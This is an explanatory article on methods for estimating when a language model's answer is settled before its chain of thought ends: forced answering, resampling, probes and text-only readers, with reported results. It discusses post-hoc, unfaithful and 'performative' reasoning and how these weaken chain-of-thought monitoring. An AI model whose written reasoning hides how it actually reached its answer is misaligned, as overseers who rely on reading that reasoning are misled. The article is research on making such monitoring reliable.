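# Estimating what a language model already "knows" about its final answer partway through a chain of thought

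## What it means for an answer to be settled before the reasoning ends

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate how far the final answer is already determined at a given point in that reasoning. The answer to one question may be determined from the first line, while for another no answer may be more likely than the others until the last step of a calculation. The finished text can look much the same in both cases, so besides reading it, researchers cut it short, rerun it and examine the model's internals.

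### How a model writes its reasoning

A large language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for each token from the vectors for that token and the tokens before it. These new vectors are the model's activations, one for each token at each layer. The model uses the top-layer activation of the latest token to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

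*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) represents the output as a single sequence of reasoning tokens followed by answer tokens. The same procedure generates both, and nothing in that procedure requires the answer to be decided only when it appears.

Within one pass through the layers, information can move from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that information can return from a high layer to a low one only through the text, when the model writes a token and the next pass takes it in at the bottom. A long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which acts as working memory. A short series may fit inside the layers, in which case the model can reach a result before writing anything about it.

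Early work obtained chains of thought by asking for them. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, opened the model's reply with "Let's think step by step". In one example, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the model multiplies 0.24 by 0.3, gets 7.2% and picks the matching option. The chains in that study averaged four sentences. Reasoning models, of which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an early one, produce chains of thought by default because their developers trained them to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes such models as showing their working. Their chains can be very long. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) prints in full a chain from OLMo-3.1-32B-Think that runs to 67,117 characters.

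### What the measurement is for

Knowing when an answer was settled is useful for oversight. Developers can have an automated monitor read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of intended misbehaviour, and *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that this works better in practical settings than watching the model's actions alone. This depends on the text containing the reasoning that matters. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc when a model produces it after its conclusion is certain. They see no strong reason to expect such reasoning to be faithful, meaning an accurate account of the process behind the answer. They also acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful. An answer settled early is therefore a reason to suspect that the reasoning after it is unfaithful, but not proof.

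This worry may grow as models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale. Part of their evidence is that models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, though the team calls this an imperfect proxy. A model that needs less writing to reach an answer has more opportunity to settle on it before it starts writing.

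Other researchers study how answers form. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) looks for single tokens that change which line of reasoning a text follows. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) asks whether a model works out the intermediate results of an arithmetic problem before it starts writing. It revisits an earlier study that used a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Before the chain began, the probe read the intermediate result 51% of the time and the answer 18% of the time. Inside the chain, it succeeded 95–100% of the time.

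Stopping once the answer will no longer change would also save the time and electricity needed to generate the remaining tokens. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) both test rules for stopping early.

These uses need different evidence. To save tokens, it is enough to know whether more reasoning would improve the answer. A measurement can establish that without showing anything about whether the written steps produced the answer, which someone relying on the chain of thought for oversight needs to know.

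### Four quantities at one cut point

Let $q$ be the question and $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n$ the steps of the reasoning. A step can be a sentence, as in Lanham et al. and Datta et al., or a paragraph, as in Boppana et al. The prefix at cut point $t$ is $x_t = (q, r_1, \dots, r_t)$, so $x_0$ is only the question and $x_n$ contains the whole chain. Let $a$ be any candidate answer and $a^*$ the final answer the model gave in the run under study.

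To measure the forced-answer distribution, $F_t(a)$, the experimenter ends the reasoning at the cut, adds a phrase that prompts for an answer, and records the probability the model gives to each option. Forcing puts the model in a position it did not reach by itself, since it would otherwise have continued reasoning.

The resampled distribution, $R_t(a)$, comes from letting it go on. The experimenter has the model continue from $x_t$ many times, each time to the end, and counts:

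$$R_t(a) = \frac{\text{number of continuations that end in } a}{\text{number of continuations}}$$

The fraction of continuations that end in $a$ estimates $R_t(a)$, the probability of ending in $a$, and more continuations give a better estimate. The stability of the original final answer $a^*$ is $R_t(a^*)$. These probabilities depend on the sampling settings. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) continues partial chains both with some randomness and by always taking the most probable path. The second method produces only one continuation, so the distribution puts 100% on a single answer, however close the alternatives were.

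If we ignore the effect of the answer prompt's wording, $R_t(a)$ is the probability-weighted average of $F_n(a)$ over all the ways the model might complete the chain. $F_t(a)$ replaces those completions with an empty one, because the answer is forced at $t$. $F_t$ and $R_t$ agree when the remaining reasoning would make no difference, but they can also agree by accident.

The average of $R_{t+1}(a)$ over everything the model might write next equals $R_t(a)$, because the present probability already takes the possible next steps into account. Suppose B is at 50% and the next sentence will move it to 90% or 10% with equal chance. The average stays at 50%. But among the runs that end in B, nine in ten went through the 90% branch, so their average after that sentence is 82%. A graph of $R_t(a)$ that includes only runs ending in $a$ will therefore tend to rise. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*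 (2026) proves a result of this kind for chains that end correctly and interprets it as the accumulation of evidence. The rise is real in those chains, but selecting them by their outcome is enough to guarantee it on average.

The probe distribution, $D_t(a)$, comes from the model's activations. Researchers collect activations from many chains, label each chain with its final answer, and train a probe to predict the label from them. Given the activations for a new prefix, the probe returns a probability for each option without the model generating more text.

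The text-only prediction, $T_t(a)$, comes from a reader with access to the words of $x_t$ but not to the first model's activations. The reader may be a person, a classifier or a second language model. Boppana and colleagues allowed their reader to reply that the text so far does not indicate an answer, which discourages it from solving the problem itself.

The activations for $x_t$ come from running the model on $x_t$, so they add no information about the outcome that someone with the text, the model's weights and unlimited computing power could not recover. A probe can still succeed where a text-only reader fails, because the model has already done computation that the reader would have to repeat. It also follows that no reader of the prefix, whether it uses the text or the activations, can on average predict the final answer better than the true $R_t$ does. If the leading answer has a 90%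 chance at every prefix in a test set, 90% is the highest accuracy any reader can expect.

An answer $a$ counts as settled at $t$ when further reasoning from $x_t$ would rarely change it, meaning that $R_t(a)$ is close to 1. The threshold for "close" is a convention. Some studies instead look back over a single finished run. Datta and colleagues find the last step at which the forced answer switched. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a run as committed once the answer the model would give directly is correct at the current cut and at every later one. A run can meet either criterion by luck, when other continuations from the same prefix would have reached different answers.

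An answer can also be settled before its wording is. For the long OLMo chain, *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* samples 16 continuations at each cut. Over roughly the first quarter of the chain, the share that reached the correct answer varied between 62% and 100%. In a later stretch it stayed at 100%, even where the next token was highly uncertain, because the alternative phrasings led to the same answer.

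### An invented example

In this invented example, a model must work out when a ferry arrives if it leaves at 14:50 and the crossing takes 2 hours and 35 minutes. The options are (A) 17:15, (B) 17:25, (C) 17:35 and (D) 18:25. The model writes four sentences: "The crossing takes 2 hours and 35 minutes. Two hours after 14:50 it is 16:50. Another 35 minutes makes it 17:25. So the answer is B." We cut the reasoning off after the second sentence.

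| Quantity at the halfway point | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer, $F_2$ | 20% | 55% | 20% | 5% |
| Final answers of 20 continuations, $R_2$ | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Probe, $D_2$ | 5% | 75% | 5% | 15% |
| Text-only reader, $T_2$ | no answer indicated | | | |

If the model is stopped here and has to answer at once, it must add 35 minutes to 16:50, which crosses the hour, in the few passes through its layers before the answer letter. It does this unreliably, answering B about 55 times in a hundred. That rate applies to the interrupted model, so it doesn't show that the original run was still close to a coin toss.

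Of the 20 continuations, 18 end in B. The model nearly always gets the sum right when it can write the third sentence, so the 90% includes the effect of a sentence it has not yet written. The figure might have been just as high when the model had seen only the question. Similarly, a pocket calculator's result is certain before anyone presses the equals key, even though no part of the machine holds it yet. A high $R_t$ therefore shows that the process is predictable from this point on, but not whether the model has already computed the answer. With 18 successes in 20, a 95% confidence interval also runs from about 70% to 97%, which is too wide to tell whether the answer passes a 90% threshold.

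If the probe is well calibrated, then when it gives its leading option 75%, that option is the final answer about three times in four. The probe can favour the final answer before the forced answer does, by picking up partial results that the model's output does not yet use. In this example, the activations might contain some information that the minutes are 25, which would rule out A and C but leave some probability on D. The probe could also give B a high probability because the model tends to favour that letter.

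The text-only reader correctly reports no answer, since neither sentence names an option or an arrival time. A reader told to predict the outcome would add the 35 minutes and choose B with near certainty. Boppana and colleagues treat a wide gap between the probe and the text-only reader as a sign of performative reasoning, in which the model keeps generating reasoning as if its answer were not yet settled. In the ferry example, the gap exists only because of the reader's instructions.

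### The model's answer, the correct answer and whether they match

Suppose the original run had made an error in its third sentence and ended in C. The model's final answer, $a^*$, is then C, while the correct answer, $y$, is still B. Whether the model will be correct is a separate yes-or-no target, and its value in this run is no. The halfway prefix is the same as before, so 90% of its continuations still end in B, while the stability of the original answer, C, is 5%. A probe that gives B 75% here looks wrong if the researcher scores it against $a^*$ but right if scored against $y$.

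Lanham and colleagues compare each forced answer with the answer the same model gave after its full reasoning, so their measure needs no answer key. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* instead measures how likely continuations are to reach the correct answer, which is $R_t(y)$ in the notation above. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trains probes to predict whether the model will be correct and reports a signal within the first few reasoning tokens. Such a probe could do well just by recognising easy questions, even if it had no information about which option the model will choose, so the study balances its sample by difficulty.

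Some work uses more than one target. Boppana and colleagues train their probes to predict the model's own final answer, but score them against the correct answer when testing them as a signal for stopping early. The correct answer suits that test because a user who stops a model early wants the right answer, but accuracy figures for the two targets are not interchangeable.

On easy tasks, the targets coincide so often that they are hard to separate empirically. On the synthetic task in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026), one model, Qwen3.5-4B, was correct in 98.7% of 1,040 runs, while another, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 51.1%. The paper analyses only the correct runs, where $a^*$ and $y$ are the same by construction, so its results on that task do not show what a probe would decode when the model's final answer is going to be wrong.

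### Why "knows" stands in quotation marks

A person who knows an answer can usually give it when asked, will stand by it after more thought, and acts on it. A language model can do one of these without the others. $F_t$ measures whether the model gives the answer on demand, and $R_t$ measures whether the answer survives further reasoning. $D_t$ measures whether an outside reader can extract the answer from the activations, a property with no everyday name. None of the three measures whether the model uses the information to produce its answer. Researchers can test that only by changing the activations and seeing whether the answer changes.

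Boppana and colleagues write freely of a model's beliefs and of what it knows internally, while Han and colleagues put the verb "know" in quotation marks. Some evidence supports this caution. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, probes decoded the carries of an arithmetic problem more accurately at the prompt than inside the chain of thought. Yet the answer the model would have given without further reasoning changed considerably along the way, and usually became stably correct only near the end. According to the paper, being able to decode an answer early does not imply that the model currently prefers that answer, or that it would still prefer it after the remaining computation.

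"Decodable" is a safer word than "known", provided the claim specifies what is decoded, at which position and with which reader. Han and colleagues found that the same kind of reader, at the same token, could recover the candidate the model was about to mention far better than its final answer. With a different model, task and reader, the final answer was easier to recover. They also warn that the information may still be there when a probe fails to train.

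## Cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer

Forced answering, also called early answering, is the most direct of the measurements. Repeating it after every step gives the distributions $F_0$ to $F_n$. The method needs no training and works on any model whose unfinished reasoning the experimenter can edit.

### The procedure

Studies differ in the details but follow the same steps:

1. Let the model reason to the end, and save the chain of thought and the final answer.
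2. Split the chain into steps, usually sentences.
3. Keep the question and the first $t$ steps, and delete the rest.
4. Append the marker that ends the model's reasoning, followed by an answer stem, meaning the opening words of an answer.
5. Read the probability of each possible next token, or let the model complete the answer.
6. Repeat for every $t$ from 0 to $n$.

In the ferry example, the experimenter would end the reasoning after the second sentence, add "The answer is", and read the probability the model assigns to each of the four options.

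A good stem makes the model very likely to answer with its next token. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, use the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and then open a LaTeX box (LaTeX is a typesetting language in which models often write mathematics). For multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues open a data field named "answer", so that the next token should be an option letter. The model that Lanham and colleagues studied in 2023 had no marker for the end of its reasoning. They added a user message asking for the single most likely answer and wrote the start of the model's reply.

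When the answer options are letters, one token is enough to show the model's answer. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) generate one token and record the model's unmodified probabilities for it. They cut the chain at every tenth of its length in tokens instead of at sentence ends. They also record how much probability falls on tokens that are not option letters. A high value means the model is not ready to answer in the required format. A researcher who looked only at the relative probabilities of the letters would miss this.

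Answers longer than one token take more work to generate and compare. Scalena and colleagues let the model write up to 64 tokens, choosing the most probable token at each step, and use software to check whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, so that 3/2 and 1.5 count as the same answer. Datta and colleagues limit their mathematics questions to those with single-token answers. They also study queries that a model writes for a search tool, and count two queries as the same if a separate language model places them close enough together in meaning.

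### Truncation curves

Lanham and colleagues introduced the method as a test for post-hoc reasoning. They gave eight multiple-choice tasks to a 175-billion-parameter model trained as a dialogue assistant and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. They forced an answer before the first sentence of each chain and again after every sentence, and plotted how often the forced answer matched the answer after the full chain.

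The resulting curve starts at the match rate for the bare question and ends at 100%, where nothing is missing. If it is high from the start, the reasoning seldom changes the answer. To reduce each curve to a single number, the team measures the area over it. Let $m(s)$ be the match rate with a fraction $s$ of the chain in place. The area over the curve is

$$\text{AOC} = \int_0^1 \bigl(1 - m(s)\bigr)\,ds$$

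Suppose a set of four-sentence chains has match rates of 40%, 50%, 60%, 90% and 100% after zero to four sentences. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area above the line of about 0.33. If the first forced answer always matched the final one, the area would be 0. The team computes the area separately for each chain length, then averages them, giving more weight to more common lengths.

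| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
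| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

On AQuA, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and the match rate stayed low until the last two sentences. On OpenBookQA and the two ARC tasks, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time.

The low values for the easy tasks follow largely from the accuracy figures. On ARC Easy, the model is right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning. Its two answers can differ only when at least one is wrong, which happens in at most 8% of cases. A flat curve on such a task shows that the model did not need the reasoning, but the curve would look the same whether the model ignored it or worked through it and reached the same answer.

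The area also had little relation to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, the reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the area was the second largest. The reasoning must have changed many answers, making nearly as many wrong as it corrected.

As a check, the team replaced one sentence of each chain with a mistaken version and let the model write the rest. This ranked the tasks in almost the same order, with areas from 0.07 for ARC Easy to 0.52 for AQuA. The agreement matters because this test lets the model finish its reasoning and answer in the usual way, without interrupting it.

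In the later *Chain-of-Probe*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tracked a model's confidence as well as its answer during reasoning. They found that the chain of thought appeared unnecessary for many questions, more often for those that take few steps to solve. They also found that many responses had a correct final answer but errors in the reasoning, and they used the pattern of confidence changes to pick out candidate answers whose reasoning was sound.

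### How often the answer changes in long chains

Datta and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models, whose chains run to hundreds or thousands of tokens. They call the series of forced answers $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$ an answer trajectory. The last change comes just after step

$$\ell = \max\{\,t : A_t \neq A_{t+1}\,\}$$

and the team counts the tokens that the model wrote once this change had taken place. If all the forced answers are the same, there is no last change.

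Their main results are for Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters. The model's forced answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Both figures are averages across four very different tasks.

Forced answers also change briefly and then revert. On mathematics questions, Qwen3-4B's answers did this within three sentences about 3.4 times per chain. The team treats these switches as noise and accepts a new answer only after it has held for several sentences in a row. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results before and after this smoothing.

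| Task | Chains with no change (raw / smoothed) | Changes per chain (raw / smoothed) | Tokens after the last change (raw / smoothed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 59% / 67% | 3.59 / 0.61 | 555 / 867 |
| Mathematics | 19% / 24% | 7.15 / 1.64 | 847 / 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 54% / 63% | 0.85 / 0.41 | 148 / 107 |
| Choosing a software tool | 98% / 99% | 0.21 / 0.02 | 647 / 856 |

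The answer almost never changed when the model had to choose a tool, but it changed in about four out of five mathematics chains. Both headline figures appear to depend on the smoothing. The smoothed token counts average 756 across the four tasks, while the raw counts average 549. In the pooled raw trajectories, the answer changed in about 37% of queries.

The token averages seem to cover only chains whose answer changed at least once. If they also included every token of the unchanged chains, nearly all the tokens in the tool-choice task would come after the last change, but the paper reports 57%. If only changed chains count, the 856 tokens for tool choice come from about 12 of 1,000 chains, yet that figure counts for a quarter of the overall average of 760. The per-task figures are therefore more informative than the overall average.

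The team found a similar pattern on harder questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions where accuracy was only 5%, half of the reasoning tokens came after the last change in the raw trajectories, and 67% did after smoothing. On problems from the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), smoothing out the flickers roughly doubled the share of reasoning that appeared to follow the decision, from 16% to 33%.

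### The commitment boundary

An answer trajectory shows which answer the model favors but not how strongly. Scalena and colleagues track the model's confidence instead. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on mathematics problems from MATH-500 and AIME 2025, logic puzzles from ZebraLogic and graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond.

Let $X_t$ be the prefix up to sentence $t$ followed by the end-of-reasoning marker and the answer stem. The step confidence is the highest probability that the model gives to any token $v$ at the start of its answer:

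$$p_t = \max_v P(v \mid X_t)$$

The commitment boundary, $b$, is the sentence at which this confidence rises the most:

$$b = \underset{1 \le t \le n}{\arg\max}\,(p_t - p_{t-1})$$

An appendix to the paper defines $p_t$ differently, as the probability of the first token of the answer that the model gives after the full chain. The two definitions agree once that answer is the most probable one, but they can differ if the model first becomes confident in an answer that it later abandons. In that case, $p_t$ rises under the main definition but stays low under the appendix's, so the boundary could fall in different places.

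The team also sorts the sentences into stages, using a threshold halfway between the confidence without reasoning and the confidence after the full chain:

$$\tau = p_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_n - p_0)$$

At or below the threshold, the model has no guess. Above it, the model has a final guess if the forced answer matches the answer after the full chain, and a mid-guess if it does not.

The team dropped from the sample every chain for a question that the model answered correctly without reasoning, and every chain in which reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. They also dropped chains in which a different forced answer began with the same token as the final answer, as 420 and 49 do when the model writes the digit 4 as a separate token. Such collisions affected about 9% of chains on average, but 57% of those from gemma on AIME.

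These filters remove the questions whose answers are most likely to be settled from the start. Nearly all the remaining chains should also end in the correct answer, because its probability has risen by at least half. The results therefore describe successful reasoning on questions that needed it, and can't be used to estimate how often answers are settled early in general.

Within this sample, confidence rises abruptly. Across 3,119 chains from gpt-oss-20b, a chain's largest rise in confidence was a median of 4.6 times its second largest (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 4.9). If confidence had built up evenly over many sentences, the ratio would be close to 1. On MATH-500, most of this model's confidence values were near either the starting or the final level.

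Where the boundary fell depended mainly on the model. For gemma it often came after only 13–23% of the reasoning tokens, depending on the dataset, and for gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the halfway threshold in every chain.

The forced answer often changed before the boundary. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's chains with at least one mid-guess were about 688 tokens long, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. Most mid-guesses recurred across separate chains for the same problem, at similar points in the reasoning. This suggests that they reflect stages in solving the problem, such as an intermediate result, rather than random guesses caused by the interruption.

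The team also tested the boundary by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems. They raised or lowered a fixed percentage of the numbers, chosen at random, by between 1 and 5. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered numbers there. In the other, they kept the whole chain and altered only numbers after the boundary. They then forced an answer and checked whether it matched the original.

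| Share of numbers altered | Answer survives when the text up to the boundary is altered | Answer survives when the text after it is altered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the reasoning up to the boundary shapes the answer and that the later reasoning, which they call epiphenomenal, has little or no effect on it.

However, the comparison is uneven. The model still had a correct copy of everything before the boundary when the team altered the later numbers, but when they altered the earlier numbers, they had also deleted the later text, which might have restated the correct values or corrected the error. A fairer test would alter the early numbers and leave the later text in place. Altering half of the later numbers also changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the later text can influence the forced answer, even if in the original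 run it only confirmed what was already there. This test alone cannot show whether those later steps of the written reasoning are idle in a broader sense.

The team also trained attention probes to recognise the three stages from the model's activations. On MATH-500, the probes detected the final guess at or shortly after the boundary in 92% of chains for gpt-oss-20b, 98% for Qwen3-14B and 62% for gemma. The training labels came from forced answers, so the probes' success shows that the activations carry the same information, but is not independent evidence that the boundary marks a decision.

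### Whether the content of the reasoning matters

A forced answer might become more accurate later in the chain for reasons unrelated to the content of the reasoning. By then the prompt is longer, looks like a worked solution, and contains words related to the answer. Ballon and colleagues separated these possibilities in tests of five models from the Qwen3 and gpt-oss families on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions with up to ten options each.

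With the original reasoning, forced-answer accuracy increased throughout the chain. On GPQA Diamond, it rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with all of it, depending on the model. The team then replaced the reasoning with other text of the same length. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy relative to no reasoning, across models and both sets of questions.

| Text in place of the reasoning | Change in accuracy |
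|---|---|
| The original reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Reasoning about a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The original tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |

Length and the style of a worked solution contribute almost nothing on their own. The shuffled text keeps some of the gain, probably because it still contains words that point to the answer. Most of the gain requires the original reasoning in its original order, so a forced answer reflects the content of the prefix.

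Accuracy rose most steeply in the last 40% of the chain. This is consistent with answers stabilising early, because the two results describe different questions. A model can keep the same answer throughout on most questions and still become considerably more accurate on the rest late in the chain.

Ballon and colleagues also found that the format of the answer can distort the measurement. In 27% of its chains, Qwen3-8B wrote its answer in a LaTeX box. This biased its forced answers towards A, and accuracy fell between the cut at 90% and the end of the chain. From the forced answers alone, a reader might have concluded that the model changed its answer late in its reasoning. The exact wording of the stem mattered less. For the Qwen3 models, results followed the same pattern whether the stem mentioned the user's limited time or only closed the reasoning.

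### Forcing an answer before any reasoning

The extreme case is a cut at $t = 0$, before any reasoning. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained to predict real-world events, often from news articles in the prompt. To force a forecast, they gave the model an empty reasoning block followed by the start of an answer. They sampled ten forced forecasts for each question, and ten more after the model had reasoned freely.

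They also read the probabilities of the forced answers directly from the model's output, without sampling. These closely matched the frequencies of the sampled forced answers, with a correlation of 0.982, so reading the probabilities directly can replace sampling many forced answers and takes less compute. The correlation does not measure how well forced answers match answers reached through reasoning.

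Agreement was weaker in that comparison. The forced answer matched the most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the questions in the main test set, and on 64% and 56% in two sets based on Al Jazeera news. Some of the mismatch may be sampling noise, since the most common of ten answers can differ from one batch to the next. The model's stated confidence was more stable. Ranking the questions by average confidence gave similar orders with and without reasoning, with rank correlations of 0.90, 0.87 and 0.78.

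The paper concludes that forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins. Its best evidence is that reasoning achieved little, raising accuracy on the main test set by only 1.9 percentage points. Of the questions where the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected 4% and settled on the same wrong answer in 72%. But "largely" is imprecise, since the most common answer still changed on between a third and nearly half of the questions.

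The spread of the answers forced before reasoning was also related to accuracy. The team sorted the questions into thirds by how widely the probability was spread over different answers. With reasoning, accuracy rose from 54% to 56% when the probability was concentrated on one answer, from 35% to 39% in the middle third, and from 9% to 13% when the probability was widely spread. The prompts in the last group seldom contained the correct answer. Sarfati and colleagues use this spread to decide which questions to answer without reasoning, which saves tokens.

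A model may settle on its answer early when forecasting, because the relevant evidence is often already in the prompt and a forecast does not usually require a long series of calculations that build on each other. The algebra problems in AQuA do require such calculations, and the answer forced without reasoning usually differed from the final one on those problems.

### What the model can infer from the partial text

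One objection to all these studies is that forced answering only tests what a reader could infer from the partial text. If that text contains most of a solution, any capable model could finish it, so the forced answer wouldn't show what the model had computed when it wrote that text.

A token's activations never depend on later tokens. When an experimenter appends a suffix to force an answer, the activations for every token of the prefix therefore stay as they were in the original run, apart from small rounding differences. The suffix tokens draw on the same activations that the next reasoning token would have used, so in this respect the forced answer comes from the same internal state as the original continuation.

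If the experimenter instead copies the partial reasoning into a new prompt, after some worked examples or inside a user message, each token follows a different context, so the model computes new activations for all of them. The experiment then tests how the model processes quoted reasoning. Smaller changes can also matter. Ballon and colleagues convert each slice of reasoning back into text before giving it to the model, so a cut in the middle of a word may produce different tokens at the end of the prefix.

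The objection still partly holds even though the prefix activations are unchanged, because the model does more computation as it processes the suffix. It may do the last addition only after the cut, as in the ferry example. A forced answer doesn't show whether this happened or the result was already in the prefix activations.

Another experiment by Ballon and colleagues suggests that the text alone has a large influence on the forced answer. They took partial chains that had led one model to a wrong forced answer, gave the text to a different model without the first model's activations, and forced it to answer too. On GPQA Diamond, the second model gave the same wrong answer in 28–51% of cases after a fifth of the chain, and in 50–66% after four fifths. Not all of this overlap comes from the text, because different models can share the same misconceptions, and the questions that remain wrong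 late in a chain may be harder. A forced answer that agrees with the final one shows that the prefix was enough for this model to produce the answer with a little more computation, but not that the model had already produced it.

### Reasoning after the cut

The extra computation is a larger problem when the model continues to reason in its answer, which it can do even after the reasoning block is closed. Scalena and colleagues allow up to 64 tokens for the answer, and they describe gemma beginning an answer with 21 and finishing the calculation inside the answer box as 21+56−7=70. A researcher who looked only at the completed answer would wrongly conclude that the model had reached 70 before the cut, and would place the commitment boundary too early.

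When only a single token is read as the answer, such as an option letter or a single-token number, the model cannot write out further steps. This gives the multiple-choice results of Datta and colleagues and of Ballon and colleagues an advantage over measurements based on longer answers.

The model can still do some hidden computation even then, because it processes every token of the suffix through all its layers, and a longer suffix gives it more room to do so. The available evidence suggests the effect is small. Lanham and colleagues replaced entire chains with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain for each question, and accuracy did not improve. The random tokens in the study by Ballon and colleagues also had little effect. But neither test combined filler with a partly finished solution, where a few extra passes might complete the last step.

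A model forced to answer in one token is also much less accurate than one allowed to keep reasoning. In the experiment with a second model, Ballon and colleagues sometimes let that model continue the first model's reasoning before answering. Given the first fifth of the chain on GPQA Diamond, it answered correctly in 43–68% of cases, compared with 21–34% when it had to answer at once. Forcing an answer can therefore make a model seem further from its eventual answer than it is, while a generous token limit can make it seem closer.

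### Finding the last change in hindsight

The answer trajectory raises a statistical problem because a researcher can identify the last change in the answer only after the chain has ended. Some stretch with the same answer will always follow that change, even if the answer never settled.

Suppose that the forced answer changes with the same probability $q$ at every step, regardless of what has gone before. It is then no more stable at the end of the chain than at the beginning. The probability that exactly $k$ unchanged steps follow the last change is $q(1-q)^k$, for a chain long enough that its beginning does not matter. The expected number of unchanged steps is

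$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} k\,q(1-q)^k = \frac{1-q}{q} \approx \frac{1}{q}$$

when $q$ is small. If the answer changes at 5% of steps, we should expect about 19 unchanged steps at the end. In a chain of 60 steps, the expected number is slightly lower, at 18, because the chain sometimes contains no change at all. That is 30% of the chain. A researcher might describe it as reasoning after the decision, even though the next step would be just as likely to change the answer as any earlier one.

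A rough calculation shows how much this matters for Datta and colleagues' results. If $m$ changes fall at random points, they divide a chain into $m+1$ stretches of equal average length, so on average $1/(m+1)$ of the chain follows the last change. In Qwen3-4B's mathematics chains where the answer changed at least once, it changed about 8.9 times on average. By chance, we would therefore expect about 10% of the chain to follow the last change, or closer to 20% if the number of changes varies widely between chains. The reported share is 43%, so the answers do become more stable towards the end.

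Smoothing weakens this evidence. Removing flickers makes the last change appear earlier, but it also raises the share we should expect from chance. After smoothing, chains with any change have about 2.1 changes each, which gives an expected share of 32% to 38%. The reported share is 52%, so chance could account for well over half of it. For AIME 2026, the smoothed share is 33%, not far above the 26% that the same calculation gives.

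The commitment boundary can also be identified only in hindsight, because finding the largest rise in confidence requires the whole chain. The high confidence that follows it is partly a selection effect, since the sample includes only chains in which reasoning had substantially raised the probability of the correct answer by the end.

The researcher can avoid this problem by taking all chains whose forced answer has stayed the same for, say, ten steps and measuring what proportion change later. If that proportion falls as the answer holds for longer, the answers are settling. If it stays constant, the stretches without change are what chance would produce. This method still averages over many different questions. To find out whether the answer was settled at a particular point in one chain, the researcher has to let the model continue from that point many times.

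## Continuing many times from the same point

Resampling estimates $R_t(a)$, the probability that the model ends in answer $a$ if it goes on reasoning from the cut.

### The procedure

Continuations of one prefix soon differ in wording. The question is how often they also differ in their answers.

1. Save a finished chain and its final answer, $a^*$, and cut the chain after step $t$, as for forced answering.
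2. Have the model continue from the cut $N$ times, with a new random seed each time and the sampling settings of the original run.
3. Extract the final answer from each continuation and count the answers.
4. Repeat for other values of $t$.

The experimenter appends nothing to the prefix, so the model never has to respond to an interruption. If $k$ of the $N$ continuations end in the original answer $a^*$, its estimated stability is $\hat{R}_t(a^*) = k/N$. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* uses 128 continuations per cut and defines the potential of a partial chain as the share of continuations that end in the correct answer.

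Some continuations reach the token limit without giving an answer. They need their own category, because leaving them out would favour answers that the model reaches quickly.

### How many continuations are enough

Each continuation either ends in $a^*$ or does not, so the count follows a binomial distribution. If the true stability is $p$, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

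| Continuations | Standard error when the true share is 0.7 | Highest rate of other answers compatible with none observed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.23 | 53% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 14% |
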